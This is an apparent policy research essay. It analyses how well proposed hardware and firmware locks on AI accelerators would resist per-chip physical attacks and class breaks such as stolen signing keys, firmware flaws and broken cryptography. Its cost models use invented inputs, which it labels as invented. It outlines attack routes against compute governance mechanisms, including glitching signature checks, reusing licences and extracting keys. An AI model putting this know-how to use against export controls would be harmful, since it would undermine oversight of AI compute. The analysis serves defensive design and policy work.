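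Discovery took years in most of these cases, so speeding it up could matter more than speeding up distribution. The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that starts PCs and servers. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that AI systems at the two companies had independently found the same flaw in the EDK II code that starts a computer over a network.

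Google's firmware team found the flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, which checks possible flaws and removes duplicates before an engineer sees them. The team then wrote an attack that switched off the firmware's signature checks, and the test machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still enabled. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September from the code alone. It also wrote a fix and tests, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

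The flaw dated from 2008, but its age alone doesn't show that it was hard to spot, because people may not have been searching for it for all 18 years. The package that contained it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Better evidence comes from January 2024, when researchers published nine other flaws in the package's code for IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system. They did not report this flaw, although that code had contained a copy of it since 2010.

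AI also appears to help turn flaws into working attacks, which often requires linking several flaws together, as evasi0n did. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five complete attacks that an unreleased model developed over a few months, including one that bypassed the Android lock screen. The Switch 2 jailbreak, made partly by OpenAI's Codex, is closer to the restrictions discussed here.

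None of these flaws was in a boot ROM or a chip's circuits, and anyone can read EDK II's code. Makers rarely publish their boot ROMs, so somebody first has to extract the code from one unit, as researchers did by glitching the early Switch. AI makes this physical work more valuable, because a model can then search the code for a flaw that affects every unit.

Flaws may also stay secret for less time. Anthropic's model found the same flaw about four months after Google did, while Google's discovery was still confidential. Anyone who keeps a flaw for private use now has to expect that someone else with a similar model will find it.

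Fixing vulnerabilities has not sped up to match. The EDK II project published its advisory on 22 October, but each manufacturer still has to put the fix into the firmware for each of its products. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) said that this could take months. A maker can use the same AI tools to check a boot ROM, but this only helps before the chip is manufactured. Attackers can keep searching with better AI models for as long as the chip is in use.

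In the cost model, all of this lowers F. Suppose that AI cut the development cost of both attacks in the earlier worked example by nine-tenths, an invented figure, and left the unit costs of $1 and $500 unchanged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software exploit on 10,000 devices | $2,010,000 | $210,000 |
| Bench procedure on 10,000 devices | $5,200,000 | $5,020,000 |
| Number of devices at which the two cost the same | about 3,600 | about 360 |

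The software exploit becomes about 90% cheaper, while the bench procedure becomes less than 4% cheaper. The two now cost the same at about 360 devices, so rarity protects a product much less than before.

AI can save some bench work, for example by running a long search for glitch settings overnight, but most of that work is done only once, however many devices are attacked. Somebody still has to open each device, solder the board or grind away the chip's package, and pay for the units that break.

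## What changes when the devices are a few hundred thousand accelerators?

A class break on a games console has to reach millions of households, and most owners never use it. Accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models, cost over a hundred times as much as a console, and a few organisations hold thousands each. These differences change how much a per-device attack is worth and how a class break would be used.

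### How many chips are at issue

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. These chips had no licence lock, but their number suggests how many devices a restriction would have to work on despite their owners' resistance.

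Three groups have published estimates. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the 2024 figure at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made a new one. These are the medians:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 | | |
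| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |

Epoch AI's 90% range for the two years is 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. It worked from the export side by listing every alleged diversion and adjusting for false allegations and unnoticed smuggling, and from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one handles. The greatest uncertainty is in the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI put at 10% to 80%.

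The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI followed CNAS in modelling the vendors. Trade records offer a separate check on one route. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nvidia, however, called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

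### Who holds them

The cases on Epoch AI's diversion list add up to about 157,000 chips, and two of them account for more than four-fifths of that total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not settled most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

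The rest of the trade is much smaller in scale. One case on the list involves a student with six chips. A vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Legal ownership is concentrated too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI development and that they typically use more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A restriction on accelerators would therefore apply to some owners with a few dozen chips and a few with tens of thousands, and the large owners could afford a laboratory.

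An attacker does not need all of the accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, names a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion as its main threat. It treats a state that attacks its own chips openly as a harder case. If each of 10,000 chips performed 10^15 operations per second in training, together they would reach 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

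### What a chip is worth

Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in April on the B300, then Nvidia's most advanced chip on the Chinese grey market. It comes in servers of eight. Dividing by eight gives a price per chip that includes its share of the server:

| B300, April 2026 | Server | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the United States | $550,000 | $68,750 |
| Price in China | about $1 million | about $125,000 |
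| One year's rent in China, at the highest reported rate | about $334,000 | about $41,700 |

The Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March. Scarcity also raised the value of old hardware. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with five-year-old A100 chips had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

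Prices can also fall quickly. In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers then offered thousands of B300s and rental prices in Asia dipped. The April figures may be near a peak.

### The claim that physical attacks do not scale

Most writing on locks for AI chips treats the need to repeat an attack on each chip as strong protection. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, James Petrie ranked cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips as the most important to prevent. Petrie thought attacks that need delicate hardware changes or expensive equipment would be much harder for many actors.

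Ansari extended the argument by sorting attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for errors in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could use glitching and similar methods, but only selectively. States could edit circuits with an ion beam or reverse-engineer a whole chip, but Ansari wrote that even for them "these attacks do not scale", because working on thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible". Ansari thought states were more likely to plant a back door during design, manufacturing or packaging that would be in every chip of a production run.

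Petrie's claim is more modest because it ranks the dangers without saying that physical attacks would be too expensive for everyone. Ansari's claim is about cost, and the paper gives no figures for it.

### Unlocking 300,000 chips one at a time

The example below applies the unit-cost formula, u = (m + qV)/(1 − q), to a fleet of 300,000 chips, well under Epoch AI's median. It sets V, the value of a ruined chip, at $68,750, the American price of a B300. Nobody has published the cost of unlocking such a chip, so the values of m and q are invented. The cheap attack resembles careful work on a circuit board, and the costly one resembles a difficult operation inside the silicon.

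| | Cheap attack | Costly attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt, m | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Chance of ruining the chip, q | 2% | 30% |
| Cost per unlocked chip, u | $2,420 | $72,300 |
| Share of the chip's price | 3.5% | 105% |
| Cost for 10,000 chips | $24 million | $723 million |
| Cost for 300,000 chips | $727 million | $21.7 billion |

The cheap attack would be a small expense. The 300,000 chips would cost about $20.6 billion to buy, and unlocking them would add $727 million, or about 3.5%. A covert project with $1 billion could unlock 10,000 chips for 2.4% of its budget. The expense would still be small if the chips were cheaper. The chips in the Supermicro case were worth about $31,000 each on average, and at that price the cheap attack would cost about $1,660 per chip, or 5%.

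The expensive attack costs $72,300 per chip, slightly more than a new chip. Ruined chips account for about $29,500 of that, and the rest is bench work. Having to repeat the attack on every chip does protect the chips in this case, at least against a buyer who could get an unrestricted chip for the same money.

The repair trade gives some idea of which column is more realistic. Around a dozen firms in China fix banned accelerators, mostly H100s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of them handled up to 500 chips a month and had 256 servers for testing, while another repaired up to 200 a month for about 10% of a chip's original price. Notebookcheck put the highest charge at $2,800 per card. If unlocking a B300 also cost 10% of its price, m would be about $6,900. At a 2% failure rate, u would be about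 $8,400, or 12% of the price, so the owner would still have good reason to pay.

These charges are for repairing cards, which is different from defeating a lock designed to resist its owner, so they are a guide only to attacks that need board work. Ansari's argument is stronger for attacks that need work inside the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* points out that the smallest features of current AI chips are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Even if an attacker solved that problem and each chip took five hours, modifying 300,000 chips in 300 days would need more than 200 machines running day and night.

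### When an attempt pays

The table counts the full price of every ruined chip as the attacker's loss, which is accurate only if the chip was worth that much while locked. A locked console still plays games and can be resold, but an accelerator whose licence has lapsed may be useless to its owner.

Let W be what an unlocked chip is worth to the attacker. Each attempt uses up a locked chip worth V, costs m, and succeeds with probability 1 − q. Leaving aside the fixed cost, an attempt pays if

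(1 − q)·W > m + V

This rule is equivalent to requiring the gain from unlocking, W − V, to exceed u. Suppose an unlocked chip is worth the Chinese price of $125,000. A smuggler buys locked chips at the American price of $68,750 and unlocks them for resale. A second attacker already owns chips that have stopped working and cannot be sold, so V is zero for that attacker.

| Attacker | Attack | Average return on an attempt | Cost of an attempt, including the chip | Does it pay? |
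|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | cheap | $122,500 | $69,750 | yes |
| Smuggler | costly | $87,500 | $98,750 | no |
| Owner of dead chips | cheap | $122,500 | $1,000 | yes |
| Owner of dead chips | costly | $87,500 | $30,000 | yes |

The costly attack deters the smuggler but not the owner of dead chips, who loses nothing by ruining one. To deter that owner through cost alone, a maker would have to raise m above $87,500 at a 30% failure rate, or above $62,500 if half of all attempts destroyed the chip. A restriction therefore gives owners the strongest reason to attack when it switches the chip off completely, because an owner whose chip can still do permitted work has something to lose.

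The failures still matter to an owner who needs a particular number of chips. To get 10,000 working chips from the costly attack, the owner would have to attack about 14,300 and spend about $429 million, a large part of a $1 billion budget. At the Chinese price, $1 billion would buy only about 8,000 unrestricted chips.

### What the waiting costs

The owner can lose more money in rent while chips wait to be unlocked than it spends on unlocking them. Suppose the owner runs 100 benches, each finishing 10 chips a day with the cheap attack. The 300,000 chips then take 300 days, and the average chip sits idle for 150 of them. At the highest rent in Reuters' report, a B300 earned about $114 a day, so the average wait costs about $17,100 per chip, about seven times the $2,420 spent on unlocking it.

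The owner's obvious response is to add benches. With 1,000 benches, the work takes 30 days and the average wait costs about $1,700 per chip. If each extra bench cost $200,000 to equip (another invented figure), the additional 900 would cost $180 million and avoid about $4.6 billion in lost rent. This overstates the saving somewhat, because rents would fall if 300,000 more chips came onto the market. Even so, a large owner would probably keep adding benches until it ran out of skilled people to staff them.

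A shortage of skilled workers may be an early limit. One hundred benches at that speed would handle about 30,000 chips a month, 60 times as many as the busiest repair firm in the Reuters report. If all dozen firms matched that firm's 500 a month, they would need 50 months for 300,000 chips and about seven weeks for 10,000.

So the queue protects a very large fleet much better than it protects the 10,000 chips that the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is meant to guard. With 100 benches and the cheap attack, a covert project would have 10,000 working chips after ten days, even though the last of 300,000 would stay locked for ten months. With the costly attack, at one attempt per bench per day, it would need about 143 days to get 10,000.

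Having to repeat an attack on every chip therefore gives real protection only if each attempt costs a large fraction of the chip's value, often destroys the chip, or takes so long that the attacker cannot get enough chips in time to use them. Ansari's claim about states may well be true of ion-beam editing on current chips, but not necessarily of every physical attack. A state that could buy 300,000 chips could afford another $2,420 or even $8,400 for each one.

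### A class break with one user

A class break avoids all of these limits. If one operator controls 80,000 accelerators, its staff can load altered firmware over the network they already use to manage the machines, without benches, ruined chips or much of a queue.

A stolen key, a back door added by an employee, or an error in one signed release could defeat Petrie's firmware lock on every chip at once. Owners could keep using the flawed release as long as they refused later updates. Ansari's supply-chain attack would have the same effect, but the attacker would do the one-time work inside the factory.

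A break also spreads differently when one company owns many of the devices. The evasi0n jailbreak reached only about 6% of iOS 6 devices in six weeks because each owner had to choose to install it, whereas a company that owns 80,000 chips can make that choice for all of them at once. Unlike modchip sellers, the company does not need to advertise, so it can keep the method secret, and the maker cannot fix the flaw without knowing about it.

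The cost model gives a rough ceiling on what such an owner would pay to find a class break. If the cheap bench attack already exists, a class break would save a project with 10,000 chips $24 million of bench work and about $6 million of lost rent, so it would be worth up to about $30 million. If only the costly attack existed and the chips were dead, the same project would save about $429 million on attempts alone. An owner of 300,000 chips with the cheap attack and 100 benches would save nearly $6 billion, mostly by avoiding the queue, though more benches would reduce that saving. An owner who expects to break a restriction anyway can therefore justify spending a lot to find a class break first, and can justify spending more if the maker makes the bench work harder.

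Small buyers would not need to find an attack themselves, because grey-market vendors sell to many customers and could unlock chips before delivery. Vendors would have to advertise that the chips were unlocked, but would not have to reveal the method.

### Inspection

The main reply is that the attacker has to avoid getting caught as well as succeed. Ansari thought that locks on AI chips did not have to be tamper-proof. Breaking the restriction should cost companies and private groups more than obeying it. An attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material.

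Random inspections work best against per-device attacks, because these leave many opened chips to find, provided that opening a chip always leaves a mark and the inspectors can choose which chips to see.

Smugglers have already shown how to undermine that second condition. Allen, in written testimony to the US House science committee, quoted an investigation which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. Epoch AI's list includes a $120 million order whose chips it counts as diverted, even though the order was big enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff.

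Remote checks cost less than site visits. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), preferred timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. According to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing checks did in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. CSET also warned that the method has significant shortcomings. Knowing where a chip is helps a regulator stop smuggling, but an owner who keeps the chips where they belong and removes a limit on their use would pass.

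Neither method does much against a class break in firmware. The chips would have no broken seals for inspectors to find, and an altered chip might send a false report about its software. Inspectors would have to look for the effects, such as a data centre that kept drawing full power after its licences had expired. They would also need permission to enter the data centre, which a state openly attacking its own chips would refuse.

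### What an owner stands to lose

Makers can also punish owners by withholding support. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service for diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure". The repair trade exists because losing official service matters to owners. Many of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, and owners had nowhere official to send them. But losing support does little to deter buyers. In April, Chinese buyers were paying nearly twice the American price for B300 servers that Nvidia would not service.

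Petrie suggested tying the warranty to the firmware update that installs the lock. This has some value for owners who bought their chips legally but none for smugglers, who have already lost the warranty.

A stronger incentive in Petrie's proposal is continued access to new chips. Chip owners who refused the update could lose the "presumption of approval" that makes future export licences easier to get. A company that plans to order the next two generations of chips would risk far more than it could gain from unlocking the current one. Companies with international business already behave as though losing access matters. Pan and colleagues reported that many Chinese technology firms avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. After the November rule on remote access, owners of B300s meant for Chinese customers offered them for sale, and at least one seller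 cited the rule.

These penalties deter firms that expect to keep trading with American suppliers, but they have little effect on a covert project, which expects to be cut off if discovered, or on a state that has decided to do without American chips.

### Delay as a benefit

A restriction that eventually fails may still have been worth having. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a fleet took 300 days to unlock, each quarter's new chips would by then be adding slightly more than twice as much computing power as when the fleet was locked, and the owner's share of the world's total would have shrunk.

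The loss is smaller for owners who cannot buy the new chips. A100 prices tripled in China, which suggests that an old accelerator can keep its value for years where supply is cut off. Unlocking a chip ten months late is still well worth it for these owners.

How much the delay helps others depends on how they use it. A rival government could use ten months to stop further exports or to negotiate. A regulator could use them to find the benches, which would need hundreds of trained workers and a steady supply of chips from data centres, but only if somebody knew to look while the work was going on. By contrast, an owner with a secret class break could keep the chips running under valid licences, prepare the altered firmware, and load it on the day the licences stopped.

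## How can a design keep one break from unlocking every chip?

No chip designer can rule out flaws, but the design determines how many chips one flaw or stolen key unlocks and how much work an attacker must still do on each chip. Proposals for AI chips range from a firmware update that makers could send out within a year to chips containing thousands of separate locks.

### A licence checked by firmware

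*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* proposes a licensing scheme that needs no new hardware. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, has a licence number and allows a set amount of computing, measured in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if the regulator's signature is valid, the file names that chip, and the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. It then counts down the cycles and stops computing at zero.

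These checks prevent an owner from reusing a licence or sharing it among chips if the chip can record used licences in memory the owner cannot rewrite. Fuses would work, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and 100 are free, licences must last at least 18 days each to cover a five-year life, so a regulator might have to wait that long to stop a chip. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends a request containing random data each time it starts. The regulator signs that particular request, so an old approval cannot be reused.

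The chip stores a minimum firmware version number that can only go up, to stop owners from reinstalling firmware that predates the licence. On chips already sold, the number goes up only when the owner installs the update, so Petrie proposes that the chip send the regulator signed proof of the change.

A thief with either of two signing keys could still unlock every chip. The regulator's key signs licences, and the maker's key signs the firmware that checks them. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that a thief would need several keys to forge a licence. This does not help if a thief steals the maker's key or a signed firmware release has a flaw, because either would let owners skip the licence check on every chip. The regulator could refuse new licences to chips that have not updated, but an owner who can skip the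 check no longer needs licences.

According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common attack on a single device is to replace the firmware and then glitch the power as the chip checks the signature. Nvidia's documentation for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate component that checks the accelerator's firmware before letting it start. An attacker may therefore be able to work on the circuit board without opening the accelerator. The unit cost would then be closer to the previous section's cheap attack ($2,420) than to its costly one ($72,300), though both figures are based on invented inputs.

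### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would help regulators find smuggled chips but would not switch them off. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. It had not become law by early December 2026, but it could pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

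By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want in the final package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called this his first sign of support but did not list the bills.

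The act would accept very different mechanisms. Newsroom America listed facility inspections, company declarations, and signals that reveal a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quoted the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms and includes "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. The mechanisms would have to be feasible on the day the act became law, which probably excludes any design that still needs years of development.

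Rehman objected that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could implement the requirements.

Inspections and company declarations do not depend on a secret inside the chip, so an attacker has no key to extract, though inspectors can still be deceived and companies can lie. The location signal is more exposed to this attack because the chip has to sign its reply with a key. An owner who takes a key out of one chip can hide only that chip. But if a firmware flaw let software read the key, an owner could copy the keys from a whole data centre and hide all its accelerators at once.

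A failed location check does less damage than a failed lock. Ansari cites an estimate that a location-check system would need several dozen servers at known positions and cost less than $1 million over several years. A regulator who learned of a break could also go back to inspections, although chips already moved would be hard to find.

### A guarded processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design puts a second, smaller processor beside the accelerator. This "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator's work and enforces rules about it. In the strongest version, it controls the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator, so an owner cannot simply disconnect it.

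An enclosure protects both processors from tampering. A fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. If they detect an intrusion, charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the accelerator. Detection could also trigger antifuses throughout the chip, permanently altering its circuits.

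This defence raises q, the chance that an attempt ruins the chip. If the failure rate of the costly attack in the previous section rose from 30% to 70%, its cost per unlocked chip would rise from $72,300 to about $260,000. For an owner whose chips are already dead, it would be $100,000, still less than the $125,000 price of a B300 in China in April. The real cost is unknown. Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but found the cost per device difficult to estimate.

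The size of the enclosure also affects the attacker's cost per chip. A sealed cabinet for a whole rack of accelerators is easier to design than a box that fits closely around each one and still lets its heat out. But an attacker who defeats the cabinet gets every accelerator inside. If defeating a cabinet of 72 accelerators cost $500,000 (an invented figure), the attacker would pay about $6,900 per chip.

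Some versions of the design would also allow class breaks. One version would disable an opened accelerator without relying on a battery. It uses a physically unclonable function, which makes a key from electrical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the irregularities and destroys the key, so an accelerator that needs the key to decrypt its firmware stops working. But every accelerator of that type runs the same firmware, and Petrie and Aarne pointed out that an attacker would need to obtain an unencrypted copy only once, perhaps from one employee of the maker. That copy would then work in every opened accelerator of that type.

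The guarantee processor is a more general problem. Ansari noted that it is a single point of failure, although it is easier to protect than circuits scattered across a chip. Its rules can change through updates that a set number of designated parties must approve, so an error in the code that checks those approvals could let an attacker unlock every chip.

Petrie and Aarne proposed publishing the design so that outsiders can audit it. They also suggested fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on each, and taking the majority result. This would catch a back door added by one manufacturer, but not an error in the instructions, because all three processors would produce the same wrong result.

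Protection built into the accelerator would also arrive slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. An attacker could use unprotected chips in the meantime.

### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the restriction across the accelerator. Up to 10,000 small security blocks would sit among the ordinary circuits, each controlling a simple step that computations depend on, such as sending data in one direction or another.

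1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
2. The owner sends these numbers to the authority that licenses the chip.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each number.
4. Each block checks the signature on its own licence and raises its allowance.
5. The allowance falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops performing its step, and the chip's results become useless.

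Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Most are in a circuit of about 9,000 gates that checks ECDSA signatures, the type Sony used on the PlayStation 3. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is part of the circuit, and the main design stores no secret.

The blocks multiply the physical work because the attacker has to bypass most or all of them without damaging the logic beside them. If each edit has a small chance p of ruining the chip, the chance that the chip survives k edits is (1 − p)^k:

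| Chance that one edit ruins the chip | Chips surviving 5,000 edits | Chips surviving 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 90% |

Even a very skilled operator who ruins a chip only once per thousand edits would almost never complete 10,000 edits and have a working accelerator. At one error per 100,000 edits, most chips would survive, but the work would still be slow. If each edit took one minute, 10,000 edits would take about 167 hours and cost about $16,700 in ion-beam time at Anderson's rental price of $100 an hour.

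With one error in 10,000 edits, the unit-cost formula gives about $163,000 per unlocked B300, more than twice the chip's US price. For an owner whose chips are already dead, the cost is about $45,000. That owner would still have a financial reason to try, but producing 10,000 working chips in 90 days would take about 2,100 machines running day and night. These figures assume a machine precise enough to edit current chips, and most common ion beams are not precise enough.

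A power supply glitch is more dangerous to this design than an ion beam because it can disturb many blocks at once. Petrie proposes that the blocks make their checks at random times, so that no single glitch could disrupt them all. Some blocks could also contain detectors that reset the usage allowance after a suspicious disturbance.

### One mistake in every block

The attacker's work multiplies with the number of blocks only if the blocks have to be defeated one at a time. Ten thousand copies of one design share the same logical errors, so a single trick may work on all of them. If the signature check accepted some malformed licence, an owner could send it to every block on every chip. The maker could not correct the blocks because they are fixed in silicon.

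The random numbers are one place where this could happen. Ten thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences. A 128-bit random number has only about one chance in 10^25 of matching one of those already licensed. But if lowering the chip's voltage made every generator produce only zeros, one licence for the number zero would satisfy every block, and owners could copy it from one another. This resembles Sony's mistake with its signatures, except that the repeated number would make an old licence reusable without exposing the signing key.

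An owner might also write a program that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls. Every chip has the same layout, so the program would run on all of them. Petrie proposed checking the layout before manufacture to make sure several blocks control each path.

The broader defence is to put several kinds of block on each chip. Some could use other signature algorithms, including ones designed to resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a counter stored in antifuses, or use a secret key shared with the authority instead of a public key.

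Suppose a chip has 2,500 blocks of each of four kinds. An attacker who finds a flaw in one kind still has to defeat the other 7,500 blocks. If each kind had a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw that attackers could find, and the flaws were independent, all four kinds would have such a flaw in only about one case in 600. Independence is hard to achieve if the same engineers design all four kinds. An attacker could also combine methods, using class breaks for three kinds and editing the remaining 2,500 blocks with an ion beam, which would take about 42 hours at a minute each.

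Petrie's last kind of block uses no cryptography. The factory programs it with 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. Before it runs, the block requires 50 of them, chosen at random. Monthly licences and occasional restarts would reveal at most about half the bits in five years. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50, which Petrie estimated would take up to a year at one guess a second.

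The estimate is probably too high if the block requests a new set of bits after each wrong guess. The attacker would have a three-in-four chance of getting each requested bit right, because they know half of the bits and would guess half of the rest correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million, so the average search would take about 20 days. But each block has different bits, so the attacker would have to repeat the guessing for every block, and could start only after years of collecting answers.

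Storing secrets in the blocks brings back a weakness of pay-TV systems, because the authority needs a copy of every secret, and anyone who stole the full list could license every chip. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block had its own 256-bit key, the list would take up 320 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

### Dividing up the signing keys

Mixing the blocks does not protect a private key that signs licences for all of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch. If 300,000 chips came in ten batches, one stolen key would unlock 30,000 chips, three times the 10,000 whose unauthorised use the design aims to prevent. Keeping each batch below 10,000 would take more than 30 keys. Because the public key is part of the circuit, the factory would also have to change the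 circuit pattern for each batch. If the authority kept all the private keys in one vault, a thief could steal them together.

Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. Suppose any three of five signers are enough, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen over the chips' lifetime. If the thefts were independent, the chance of three or more keys being stolen would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single signer. The authority could also lose two keys without disabling everybody's chips. But if all five signers used the same faulty signing software, an error like Sony's could expose every key.

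### Is there room for stronger blocks?

Ansari doubted that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors was enough for a block that could withstand attack, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to detect glitches and to keep secrets from leaking through power use and timing. The signature checker alone uses about 36,000 transistors if each gate takes four, which leaves about 4,000 for everything else.

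Part of this objection does not apply to the main design, because a block that checks a signature with a public key has no secret to leak. It still needs protection against glitches, and blocks with shared secrets also need circuits to hide those secrets. If the extra circuits made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100's transistors, which a chipmaker would be reluctant to give up. Limiting the total to 0.5% would leave room for 1,000 blocks, so an attacker would have to make only a tenth as many edits. Ansari's doubt is therefore a reason to expect less protection against physical attacks, but it does not show that the design is impossible.

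### What if somebody breaks the cryptography?

All these designs assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

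The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. It is unclear from the statement whether any signature algorithm proposed for AI chips is affected. If one is, a chip that uses it and whose key cannot be replaced would be hard to protect.

If somebody found a practical way to calculate a private key from its public key, a maker could partly repair the firmware licence by sending out an update that checked licences with a different algorithm. But the chip checks updates with a key that is often fixed in its boot ROM, and if that key used the broken algorithm, owners could sign their own firmware. They could also decline the update.

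Petrie's main kind of security block could not be repaired, so it would accept forged licences for as long as the chip worked. Keeping secrets off the chip would not help, because an attacker would need only the public key, which a laboratory could read from one unit. Having many blocks would not help either, since a computer can sign 10,000 licences almost as easily as one.

Requiring several signers would help only if they used different algorithms. Batch keys would help if calculating each private key remained expensive. With B batches and a cost K for each calculation, the attacker would pay

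C = F + B·K

where F is the cost of finding the weakness. If K were $1 million, 30 batches would add $30 million. If K were $100, they would add only $3,000, and the division into batches would be almost worthless.

Mixing algorithms gives better protection, because if one were broken, blocks that used another algorithm or no cryptography would still stop the chip. The choice of replacement also carries risk. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical break, but had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. A chip that relied on any one algorithm for ten years would lose its protection if a mathematical advance broke that algorithm in that time.

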